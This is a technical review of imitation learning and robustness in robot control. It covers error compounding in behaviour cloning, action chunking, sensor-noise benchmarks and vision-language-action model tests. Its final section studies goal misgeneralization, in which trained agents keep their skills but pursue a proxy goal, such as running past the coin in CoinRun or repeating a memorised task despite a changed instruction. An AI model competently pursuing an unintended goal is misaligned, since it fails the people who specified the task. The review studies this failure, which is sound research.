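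Close to zero, a smooth imitator that copies these actions has the form $u = ax - 0.6y$. The demonstrations don't determine $a$, because $x$ was always zero in them. Copying $-0.6y$ also cancels the effect of $y$ on $x$, which had kept system A stable. With that effect cancelled, each step multiplies $x$ by $1.4 + a$ in system A and by $a - 0.9$ in system B.

System A is stable only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4, and system B only if $a$ is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value stabilizes both. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, makes an error in $x$ grow by 15% per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

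The full construction produces that first error by adding a second group of starting states, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only estimate. From these states, the expert moves exactly to zero, while the imitator lands slightly off in the $x$ direction.

An imitator could avoid the growth in error by doing nothing, which is stable in both systems, but then it wouldn't copy the expert. If the designers knew the dynamics, they could consider only policies that stabilise the real system. If they don't know the dynamics, the theorem applies to every training method that learns only from demonstrations, even if the method is also given the cost function.

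Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result for plants that are unstable without control. In the worst case, no policy learned from expert demonstrations alone avoids exponential error growth, even if it is random or non-smooth, or has memory. The proof requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of $H$.

### When doing nothing wins

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable system of this kind and measured how far the state strayed from zero in the direction where the expert stays at zero. As they trained an ordinary network with squared error, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the state strayed further when the network was in control.

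Zero commands and random commands led to larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate because the plant is stable. Both kinds of command eventually did better than every learned policy. Among the learned policies, diffusion policies did better than the ordinary network, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved them further.

The measure favours staying near zero. A drone that received no commands would never cross the hall, so this result showed better stability, not task success. The system was also designed to be difficult. The simulation shows that low error on demonstrations doesn't guarantee good control, but it doesn't show how often real robots face such a system.

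### Escaping the result

A simpler system shows how other kinds of policy can avoid this problem. Suppose the state is a single number that follows $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, and the learner doesn't know the sign. Any smooth response $u = kx$ is unstable for one of the two signs.

A policy that alternates between $u = 1.2x$ and $u = -1.2x$ reaches zero within two steps for either sign. A policy with memory can infer the sign from its first step. A non-smooth policy can divide the line into bands that get narrower toward zero and use the band to select one of the two responses.

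A policy can also choose between them at random, so that each step either sends $x$ to zero or multiplies its size by 2.4. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 is still away from zero, but its error has grown about 6,300-fold. If the penalty for a failure is capped, such rare failures add little to the average. The theorem for simple policies doesn't apply here because this policy's randomness depends on the state.

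These are mathematical examples, and real diffusion policies may work differently. Simchowitz and colleagues describe their evidence for complex policies as preliminary.

Better data can also prevent exponential error growth. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction and the expert's loop is stable, the error bound for ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to $H$, even for an unstable plant. In the two-system example, demonstrations with $x$ away from zero would show whether the expert responds with $-1.4x$ or $0.9x$.

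### Why longer tasks aren't always harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that behaviour cloning need not get worse with the horizon at all if it uses log loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's actions. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

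$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With $R = 1$, a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.14, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Until the imitator and the expert first disagree, they see the same states, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever is in control. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$, and log loss directly limits the share of such runs. The older analysis instead multiplied the error per step by the number of steps.

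This also explains part of the difference from $T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, at most 10% of flights contain a mistake. If every step counts towards the score, each of those flights can lose up to 100, so the average loss is at most 10. If only the landing counts, each can lose at most 1, and the average loss is at most 0.1.

The guarantee holds only if the expert is among the candidate policies and the number of candidates does not grow with the length of the task. In an experiment where a network had to close sequences of brackets, longer sequences increased the loss. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

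Under the same conditions, they also proved that interactive methods such as DAgger can't improve on this bound in general, though these methods can help in particular cases. For example, the expert's first action may be very hard to copy, but a mistake there may be easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can learn the correction from a few labelled examples, while a policy trained only on demonstrations has to learn the difficult first action.

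Foster and Simchowitz measure error differently, so their results don't conflict. Foster's bound is useful only if the imitator usually matches the expert exactly, which is feasible when choosing among a few moves in a game. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function with limited slope from $n$ exact samples. The typical error can be as small as $1/n$, yet the probability of an exact match at a new point can be zero. In that case, an imitator with continuous actions differs from the expert at the first step of nearly every run, and the bound doesn't rule out losing the entire reward. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can grow exponentially.

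Foster and colleagues tested one task with continuous actions, a simulated two-legged walker, and its loss of reward didn't increase with the horizon. This is compatible with the lower bound, which concerns the worst case. They compared rewards, so the result doesn't show that the walker stayed on the expert's path.

### Adding noise to the expert's actions

Demonstrations can include recoveries if something disturbs the expert. For example, a computer can add small random changes to a pilot's commands. When the drone drifts towards the pillar, the pilot steers back, and the recording includes the kind of correction that ALVINN's training lacked. Adding noise to the observations during training is different because it doesn't move the drone.

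DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, works this way. It shapes the noise to suit the learned policy, and doing so requires several rounds of data collection. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyses a simpler version that uses noise of the same strength in every direction and a single round of collection.

In this version, the system executes the noisy command but records the expert's intended one. The data also include some flights without noise. In a nonlinear system, noise shifts the path, so a policy trained only on noisy flights can miss the noise-free path no matter how well it fits the data.

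Under these rules, the squared distance from the expert's path, summed over the run, is at most proportional to $T/\sigma^2$ times the squared error on the demonstrations, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The distance no longer grows exponentially, even if the plant is unstable without control. The guarantee requires that the plant be stable under the expert's control, that the dynamics and policies be smooth, and that the noise not be too strong. Within that limit, stronger noise gives a better bound.

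Uniform noise is enough because it enters the system through actions, as a policy's errors do. It therefore spreads the data most in the directions where errors grow fastest.

In simulation, the method matched DAgger and DART on the cheetah task and was more reliable than either on a humanoid task. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones led to very poor results on the cheetah task. Noise may be unsuitable for delicate work, such as handling small parts, because a random movement could spoil the demonstration.

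### Executing several actions at once

Most modern robot policies use action chunking. They predict a sequence of actions from one observation and execute some or all of it before using a new observation. Waiting to use a new observation gives errors time to fade if the system being controlled is stable without feedback, even though ignoring new information in the meantime seems risky.

Suppose a deviation shrinks to 80% of its size at each step if the policy doesn't react. The policy reacts wrongly, by adding half the deviation. If it reacts at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$ each time, or nearly 14-fold in ten steps. Suppose it instead plans ten actions from one observation, with each reaction 20% weaker than the one before. After those ten steps, the deviation is

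$$0.8^{10} + 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.78$$

times its original size. It swells to about 1.5 times on the way, and replanning every four steps would still make it grow, so the chunk has to be long enough.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves more generally that sufficiently long action chunks keep the total path error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, where the constant doesn't depend on the length of the task. The proof assumes that the controlled system is incrementally stable and that each chunk is what a stable policy would do in some stable imagined system.

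Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast inner controller moves the arm to each commanded position. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased success, even though the expert was a deterministic network and the policies observed the full state. On the cheetah task, where the system is unstable without feedback, chunking worked very badly.

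Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested whether the robot really has to execute whole chunks. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tried choosing the delay at random at each step. These are the success rates in simulation, in per cent:

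| Tasks | Latest observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

An old observation can help because the robot had accumulated less error at the time of the observation. In a worst-case analysis of smooth deterministic systems, Lazzati and colleagues showed that error can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps for a policy that uses the latest state. Chunks and delays of $k$ steps both reduce the bound to the same order, $(k+1)^{H/k}$, provided the policy can predict the expert's later actions accurately. For $H = 100$ and $k = 25$, these expressions give about 460,000 with chunks or delays and $10^{30}$ without them. The bound is too loose to predict a real robot's error.

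Human habits also contribute. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators paused at the handle before pulling. A policy that uses only the latest observation can't tell how long the pause has lasted. An observation from before the pause helps predict when it will end. On LIBERO-90, observations from ten steps earlier predicted the human's actions best. These habits can't fully explain why chunking helps, because it also improved success on several tasks where old observations predicted the actions hardly any better than new ones.

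A fixed delay fell well short on Tool Hang, but random delays made up most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that because chunking uses predictions made at several delays, it acts like an ensemble, a group of models whose differing errors partly cancel. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays matched or outperformed chunking, with 50 trials per method on each task.

These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, but their performance improved significantly when they executed five actions at a time. Very short sequences may still matter for fast controllers. Longer sequences delay the arm's response to changes. At 15 actions per second, a chunk of ten lasts two thirds of a second, and the arm can't respond if the object slips during that time.

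## How much does sensor noise change policies in tests?

Random errors in the observations cut the score of a policy that controls a simulated running cheetah by 84%. A policy that reduces the drag on a cylinder lost only 3% of its benefit, although the noise was several times larger than the pressure changes its sensors were measuring. Neither policy was trained with noise.

### Comparing matched runs

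A sound test runs the policy twice from the same starting state, once with clean observations and once with noisy ones. Both runs use the same seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices, such as when a gust hits a drone. The sensor noise needs its own random number generator, because drawing it from the simulator's generator could also change the gusts.

Matching the runs makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a drone lands safely from 190 of 200 starts with clean observations and from 180 with noisy ones, a drop of 5 percentage points. If the two sets of flights were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, so the drop could easily be chance. With matched flights, let $b$ be the number of starts at which noise turned a success into a failure, and $c$ the number at which it did the reverse. For $n$ starts,

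$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If noise caused ten failures and no new successes, the standard error is 1.5 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Matching the starts also reveals changes that cancel out in the success rates. If the drone fails from ten starts without noise and from ten different starts with noise, the success rates are equal, even though noise changed the outcome for 20 starts.

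A test also needs several noise levels, because doubling the noise may much more than double the drop in score. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) tested policies trained without noise at six noise levels from 0 to 0.5. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, the average score fell from nearly 500, the maximum, to about 160. In a simulation of motorway driving, it fell from about 30 to 10.

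Noise levels are hard to interpret without the units. A CartPole run ends if the pole leans more than 0.21 radians (12 degrees) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Noise of 0.5 is more than twice the angle limit but about a fifth of the position limit.

### What a success rate can hide

Success, reward and distance from the clean path need separate measurements. If $s^*_t$ is the state in the clean run and $s_t$ the state in the matching noisy run, the average distance over $T$ steps is

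$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|s_t - s^*_t|$$

If noise makes 40 of 200 drones pass a pillar on the other side and all of them still land safely, the new route shows up in $D$ but may not change the success rate or the reward.

The distance between the paths of two runs needs a baseline when the runs can't share the same random events, such as gusts of wind on a real robot. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) compares two policies by the average distance between their paths from a common start, with independent randomness in each run. By this measure, even two clean runs of the same policy end up some distance apart, so the effect of noise is only the increase over that distance.

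The simulated walker that Young and Pugeault studied is chaotic, so almost any sensor noise would soon separate a noisy run from a clean one. The distance between them at the end of a long run would therefore be similar for small and large noise, and the time they take to separate is more informative. If a robot follows the right route a second late, measuring its distance to the nearest point on the clean path and recording the delay separately avoids counting lateness as a wrong turn.

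### A large loss and a small one

Wibowo and colleagues give the cheetah results, which come from Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues that disturbs different parts of the control loop. The policy was trained to run using PPO, with no noise added. The testers then added zero-mean Gaussian noise to either its observations or its actions.

| Standard deviation of noise | Score with noisy observations | Score with noisy actions |
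|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 (84% lower) | 3,790 (34% lower) |
| 0.15 | 616 (89% lower) | 3,072 (47% lower) |

Wibowo and colleagues warn that action noise and observation noise with the same standard deviation aren't necessarily equally strong disturbances. An error in an action reaches the joints at its original size, while an error in an observation first passes through the network, which amplifies it if the network responds steeply to its inputs. The cheetah's policy also receives 17 readings at once, so several errors can push one joint in the same direction.

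The score mainly measures forward speed, so a fall from 5,751 to 901 means the cheetah covered much less ground. The score doesn't show whether the cheetah slowed down, stumbled or slid along on its back.

Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, found the opposite in a simulated flow past a cylinder. The cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides, which increases drag. Their policy reads 12 pressure sensors behind the cylinder and controls two jets, at the top and bottom. Trained without noise, it reduced drag by 18.4%. The researchers then added a new random error to every reading.

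| Noise, as a share of average pressure | Drag reduction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 13.1% |

At the 10% level, the noise's standard deviation was already more than five times the size of the real pressure variations. Policies trained with noise did no better overall and seemed slightly less robust.

Paris and colleagues give two likely reasons. Feedback lets the policy correct a wrong action at the next step, and errors that are independent between readings don't keep pushing the flow in the same direction. The timing supports this explanation, because one cycle of vortex shedding lasts about 22 control steps, so the flow receives many separate errors before it changes much.

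Drag reduction can stay steady even when noise greatly changes what the policy does. At the highest noise level, the random part of the policy's commands to the jets was about 30 times larger than the normal variation in those commands, yet drag was still 13.1% lower than without control.

The consequences of a mistake also differ between tasks. If the jets act wrongly, the flow drifts back towards its usual vortices and the policy can try again, but a body that has lost its balance may not recover. *Biomechanic Posture Stabilisation via Iterative Training of Multi-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hossny and Iskander, 2020) tested a policy that keeps a simulated human body standing by controlling 22 muscles. The policy coped with noise of 1.15 degrees in angles and 2 centimetres in positions. With twice that noise, the body stood for 25 seconds, and with four times as much, it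 stood for 10.

### Constant errors and fresh ones

The errors in the flow experiment changed at every step. *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2023) compared such errors with ones that stay constant throughout a run, using a policy that pushes a box across a table to a target position and angle. A run succeeds if the box stops within 0.75 centimetres and 0.17 radians of the target in 30 seconds or less.

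This policy had an advantage over the previous ones because it was trained with both kinds of error, each with standard deviations of 0.1 centimetres and 0.02 radians. It also had a memory of earlier observations and was trained to recover from random shoves to the box.

Each entry in the table gives the success rate and the average time to reach the target over 1,000 runs. Angle errors increased along with position errors, up to 0.09 radians.

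| Constant error | No fresh noise | Fresh noise 0.1 cm | Fresh noise 0.3 cm | Fresh noise 0.45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1%, 4.9 s | 99.7%, 4.7 s | 99.4%, 5.1 s | 99.0%, 5.4 s |
| 0.1 cm | 99.0%, 4.8 s | 99.2%, 5.0 s | 99.0%, 5.1 s | 99.2%, 5.4 s |
| 0.3 cm | 95.7%, 6.2 s | 97.0%, 6.0 s | 97.2%, 6.4 s | 96.4%, 6.8 s |
| 0.45 cm | 84.5%, 9.1 s | 87.5%, 8.8 s | 91.3%, 8.3 s | 90.6%, 9.0 s |

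On its own, the largest noise resampled for each observation left the success rate almost unchanged but made the robot 10% slower. A constant error of the same size caused 15.5% of runs to fail and nearly doubled the time the successful runs took.

Simple geometry explains many of the failures. If the policy moved the box exactly to where the sensor showed the target, a constant error of 0.3 centimetres in each direction and 0.06 radians would leave the box outside the permitted area in about 5% of runs, close to the 4.3% that failed. For the largest error, the same calculation gives 29%, well above the actual 15.5%. This may be because some boxes came to rest inside the permitted area on the way, which counts as a success.

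Fresh noise helped when the constant error was large. Adding 0.3 centimetres of it raised the success rate from 84.5% to 91.3%, which is too much to be chance with 1,000 runs in each condition. The gain from 99.1% to 99.7% in the top row could be chance. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that varied observations trigger useful behaviour. For example, a constant error may make the policy stop pushing because the box appears to have arrived, and a little noise could make it start again.

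### Robot models with cameras

Vision-language-action models receive several kinds of input, so a fault in one may matter less if another supplies the same information. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO. The 22 perturbations, each applied at three strengths, affected the camera images, the written instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, the execution of its commands, or the scene itself. Each task had five seeds, and every perturbed run had a matching clean one, for a total of 93,800 runs.

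| Model | Clean success | Perturbed success | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

Under perturbation, the top two models and the last kept their ranks, but CogACT rose from fifth to third and AVA-VLA fell from joint third to fifth. AVA-VLA's clean score was only two runs out of 200 higher than CogACT's, but CogACT scored nearly 9 points higher under perturbation.

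These averages depend on the mix of perturbations. Ten of the 22 affect the cameras and only two affect the scene, so the ranking might be different for a robot with reliable cameras and a slow network connection.

Individual faults change the order much more. The next table gives the success rates of five models at the mildest and strongest levels of each fault. Pose noise affects the measured position and angle of the robot's hand, or end effector. Its standard deviation was 1 centimetre and 5 degrees at the mildest level, and 5 centimetres and 15 degrees at the strongest. Joint noise rose from 0.01 to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). For missing readings, the mildest level replaced 10% of the robot's readings of its own position with the previous value, and the strongest replaced all of them with zeros. Blur spread each pixel over 5 pixels at the mildest level and 15 at the strongest, and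 commands arrived one step late at the mildest level and five steps late at the strongest.

| Model | Pose noise | Joint noise | Missing readings | Motion blur | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 68.5 → 31.0 | 76.0 → 72.5 | 69.5 → 70.5 | 65.0 → 0.5 | 72.5 → 35.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 65.0 → 32.5 | 71.5 → 62.0 | 68.0 → 0.5 | 65.5 → 64.5 | 65.0 → 42.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 59.5 → 16.5 | 66.0 → 60.5 | 59.5 → 64.5 | 63.0 → 53.0 | 60.0 → 21.0 |
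| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.0 → 11.5 | 67.5 → 57.0 | 61.0 → 6.5 | 56.0 → 2.0 | 59.0 → 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 47.0 → 11.0 | 55.0 → 47.5 | 51.5 → 55.0 | 4.0 → 1.0 | 51.0 → 15.5 |

The two best models were vulnerable to different sensor problems, so a single robustness score would not be enough for a buyer to choose between them. Strong blur reduced π0.5's success rate to 0.5% but hardly affected TBD-VLA. Removing all readings of the robot's own position reduced TBD-VLA's success rate to 0.5%, while π0.5 still succeeded in 70.5% of runs, presumably because it could see the arm.

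Blur also did far more harm than random pixel noise, though the strengths of the two faults aren't directly comparable. π0.5 still had a success rate of 70.0% under the strongest pixel noise. This may be because random errors can partly cancel across neighbouring pixels, while blur removes fine detail from the whole image.

The same caution applies to late and missing commands. Delaying commands did more damage to every model than randomly dropping up to 20% of them. After a dropout, the next command still fits the current situation, but a delay makes every command out of date.

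The effect of pose noise is harder to explain. UniVLA succeeded in 55.0% of runs with all its position readings set to zero, but in only 11.0% with noisy pose readings. Perhaps a plausible false reading misleads a network more than an obviously empty one. Another possibility is that the noise affects more than the model's input. According to its specification, the benchmark removes readings at the sensor but adds pose noise to the "state".

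### How much of the drop is due to the faults?

Even nearly harmless changes in *LIBERO-MOR* came with large drops in success. When images were saved as JPEG files at a quality setting of 90, which should barely alter them, π0.5 succeeded in 74.5% of runs, compared with 97.0% of clean runs, and TBD-VLA in 64.5%, compared with 95.5%. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Even more surprisingly, π0.5 did better with five extra objects on the table (93.0%) than with one (75.5%).

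This pattern, which Chen and colleagues don't explain, suggests that something besides the faults lowered success in most perturbed runs, such as a difference in how the test software handled those runs. Higham and colleagues, who also tested π0.5 on LIBERO tasks, found a drop of less than 6 points under sensor noise. The falls of 34 to 45 points in average success are therefore weak evidence of how much the faults themselves lowered success. Comparisons between mild and strong versions of one fault are safer, because both results probably include the unexplained loss. π0.5's success was only 3.5 points lower under strong joint noise than under mild joint noise, while the difference was 37.5 points for pose noise and 64.5 for blur.

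Across these studies, policies coped better when errors changed quickly rather than staying constant, when the task left time to correct a mistake rather than ending with one fall, and when another input supplied the same information. But no study varied these factors one at a time. The cheetah and flow policies had trained without noise and the box-pushing policy with it, and each test used its own noise scale, so the comparison can't show which factor matters most.

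### The few tests that measure the path

Most of these results are scores or success rates. *LIBERO-MOR* records only whether each run succeeded, and Chen and colleagues list path quality as a topic for future work. Young and Pugeault measured paths, but only for a single small change to the state. When they added ongoing noise to the observations, they compared rewards.

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) tests policies for simulated robots that pick up a can or fit a nut onto a peg. Every policy was tested on the same seeds with clean readings, with fresh noise, and with a constant offset in the object's measured position. Malili recorded success and where the gripper was, relative to the object's true position, when it first began to close. If a 10-millimetre offset moves this point by 10 millimetres, the full offset has passed into the robot's aim.

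Most of the policies had trained with noisy positions and learned to rely on them less. To measure this, Malili took single moments from human demonstrations and shifted the object's measured position by 5 millimetres in either direction. On the nut task, policies trained with 12 millimetres of noise changed their actions 23% as much as policies trained without noise. On that basis, a 10-millimetre offset should move their aim by little more than 2 millimetres.

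When the policies were in use, the offset moved the aim more than the single-moment test implied in all 15 that passed checks set in advance. Eight of them matched Malili's prediction that the aim would follow the offset fully.

The closed loop explains the difference. In a demonstration, a human steers the hand towards the real object, so the policy learns to use the hand's position, along with the noisy reading, as a clue to where the object is. When the policy is in control, it steers the hand towards the false position, and the hand's position comes to match the noisy reading. Until the gripper touches something, the robot cannot distinguish a constant 10-millimetre offset in the reading from a real 10-millimetre shift in the object's position.

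Testing a network on recorded observations can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a constant error. Malili's measure covers only the moment when the gripper starts to close, so it would still miss a change in the robot's route to the same grasp.

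## When does an agent stay capable but do the wrong thing?

A robot arm that misreads an object's position by 10 millimetres can still reach, close its gripper and lift in the right order, but slightly to one side of the object. It has kept its skill but uses it in the wrong place. By contrast, a car that circles in fog because its network's output has reverted to a constant has lost the ability to steer.

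Even with perfect sensors, a policy can keep its skill and do the wrong thing. Suppose a drone's training flights all ended at a target beside the far door of a hall, and someone moves the target to a corner. The drone might fly into a wall, or it might fly smoothly around a pillar and land beside the door, where the target used to be. The success rate is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a loss of skill from skilled flight to the wrong place.

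*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. Flying into a wall would instead be a failure of capability generalization.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this failure experimentally, using video games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the run. The researchers trained the policy with PPO, and its only input is the pixels of the screen.

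During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way.

The reward function in CoinRun was correct throughout, since it rewarded agents only for getting the coin. The agents scored poorly in the test, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward, where an agent does something unwanted and still scores highly.

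The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it by chance, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents trained without misplaced coins did slightly better than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

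### Aims that training never separates

Let $R$ be the reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the original training levels, a run that earns one also earns the other, so for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R' \mid \pi]$$

The researchers rewarded $R$, but training would have gone the same way if they had rewarded $R'$. The policy's behaviour when the two rewards differ therefore depends on something else, such as the network's architecture or the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy, meaning a substitute aim that is simpler to learn than the real one or gives more frequent feedback.

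More levels of the same kind wouldn't help. CoinRun's levels already varied enough for the agents to cope with new obstacles, but none of them paid more for heading to the coin than for heading right. Suppose instead that a share $p$ of the levels has a misplaced coin, and that an agent running right hits it by accident in a share $q$ of those levels. Compared with an agent that always reaches the coin, it loses on average

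$$10\,p\,(1-q)$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.5$, the loss is only 0.1 out of 10, but it always favours the coin. With $p = 0$, nothing favours either aim. Demonstrations can have the same gap, as in the two-system example by Simchowitz and colleagues, where one state variable was always zero.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when training distinguishes it from the intended one, if the distinction is too weak. In a maze game, researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then retrained it with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it relied on the location until the region was quite large. Perhaps an agent that heads for the corner loses little reward when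 the cheese is only a few squares away, while in CoinRun an agent that runs past the coin and stays at the end gets no reward.

A proxy can also be a colour rather than a place. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. In the test, the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because nothing in training favoured shape over colour.

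In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

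### Robot arms that repeat a familiar task

Vision-language-action models receive a written instruction that is supposed to set their aim. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models and variants on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, changing one aspect of each task at a time. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Original | New starting pose of the arm | New camera view | New object layout |
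|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 59.7 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 4.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 70.4 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 41.1 | 4.0 | 63.9 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 24.8 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 31.6 |

Success rates like these, or those in *LIBERO-MOR*, don't show whether an arm lost its skill or used it on the wrong thing. When the camera changed, the arm more likely lost its skill. The testers moved only the external camera, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera did much worse than the version with one (16.8% against 59.7%).

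The layout tests included extra objects, moved targets or both. For five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, extra objects alone lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is instead of what it is.

In the next tests, the researchers changed the instruction. When they left it blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success remained largely unchanged on the one of LIBERO's four task groups that involves picking up different objects. Success dropped significantly only on the group with the longest tasks. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the policy can predict the right motion from the image alone, just as an agent can reach the coin by going to the end of the level if the coin is always there.

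Carrying on as usual is clearly wrong when the instruction changes, but not when it is blank, because a blank instruction has no correct response. When the researchers replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" and made similar swaps in other tasks, success fell almost to zero. In the runs they examined, the models still tended to carry out the original task, so an arm would pick up the soup when asked for the sauce.

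Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found similar behaviour when they changed the objects. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they swapped the bottle for a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". Zhou and colleagues describe these examples as qualitative.

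The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the target object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4 units. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs with changed positions, and the other two models in none. When the models failed, the arm moved towards the object's usual location.

π0 therefore scored 70.4% with new layouts in one benchmark and zero with new positions in the other. The results aren't necessarily in conflict. The first figure includes runs in which the target stayed in place and only other objects appeared, and the distances may also have differed.

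Zhou and colleagues point out that ordinary LIBERO scores don't reveal the problem because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where the objects start. A policy that repeats a memorised motion can therefore score above 90%.

### A heavier carton of milk

A policy that repeats a motion should lift a full carton the same way as an empty one. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested this with six vision-language-action models on 23 LIBERO tasks, with 20 runs per task and condition. In 13 tasks the container was closed, so only the instruction could indicate its weight. For example, "the milk" became "the full carton of milk", and the carton's mass rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. In the other ten tasks the instruction stayed the same, but the mug or bowl was visibly full of coffee or soup.

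People lift heavier objects later and more slowly. To find out whether the models did anything similar, Xu compared the ten commands that followed the moment when the gripper closed. Let $d_{OX}$ be the average difference between runs in the original condition and runs in the changed one, and $d_{OO}$ and $d_{XX}$ the average differences between repeated runs within each condition. Then

$$R = \frac{d_{OX}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{OO}+d_{XX})}$$

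If $R$ is 1, the change made no more difference to the commands than simply running the same task again.

When the instruction named the full containers, five of the six models had values between 0.99 and 1.05 for the vertical part of the commands. The sixth, SmolVLA, had a value of 1.38 and lifted more slowly. It also lifted more slowly when the instruction named an "empty carton" (1.35) or just a "carton" (1.40), with no added mass, so it was responding to the new wording rather than the weight.

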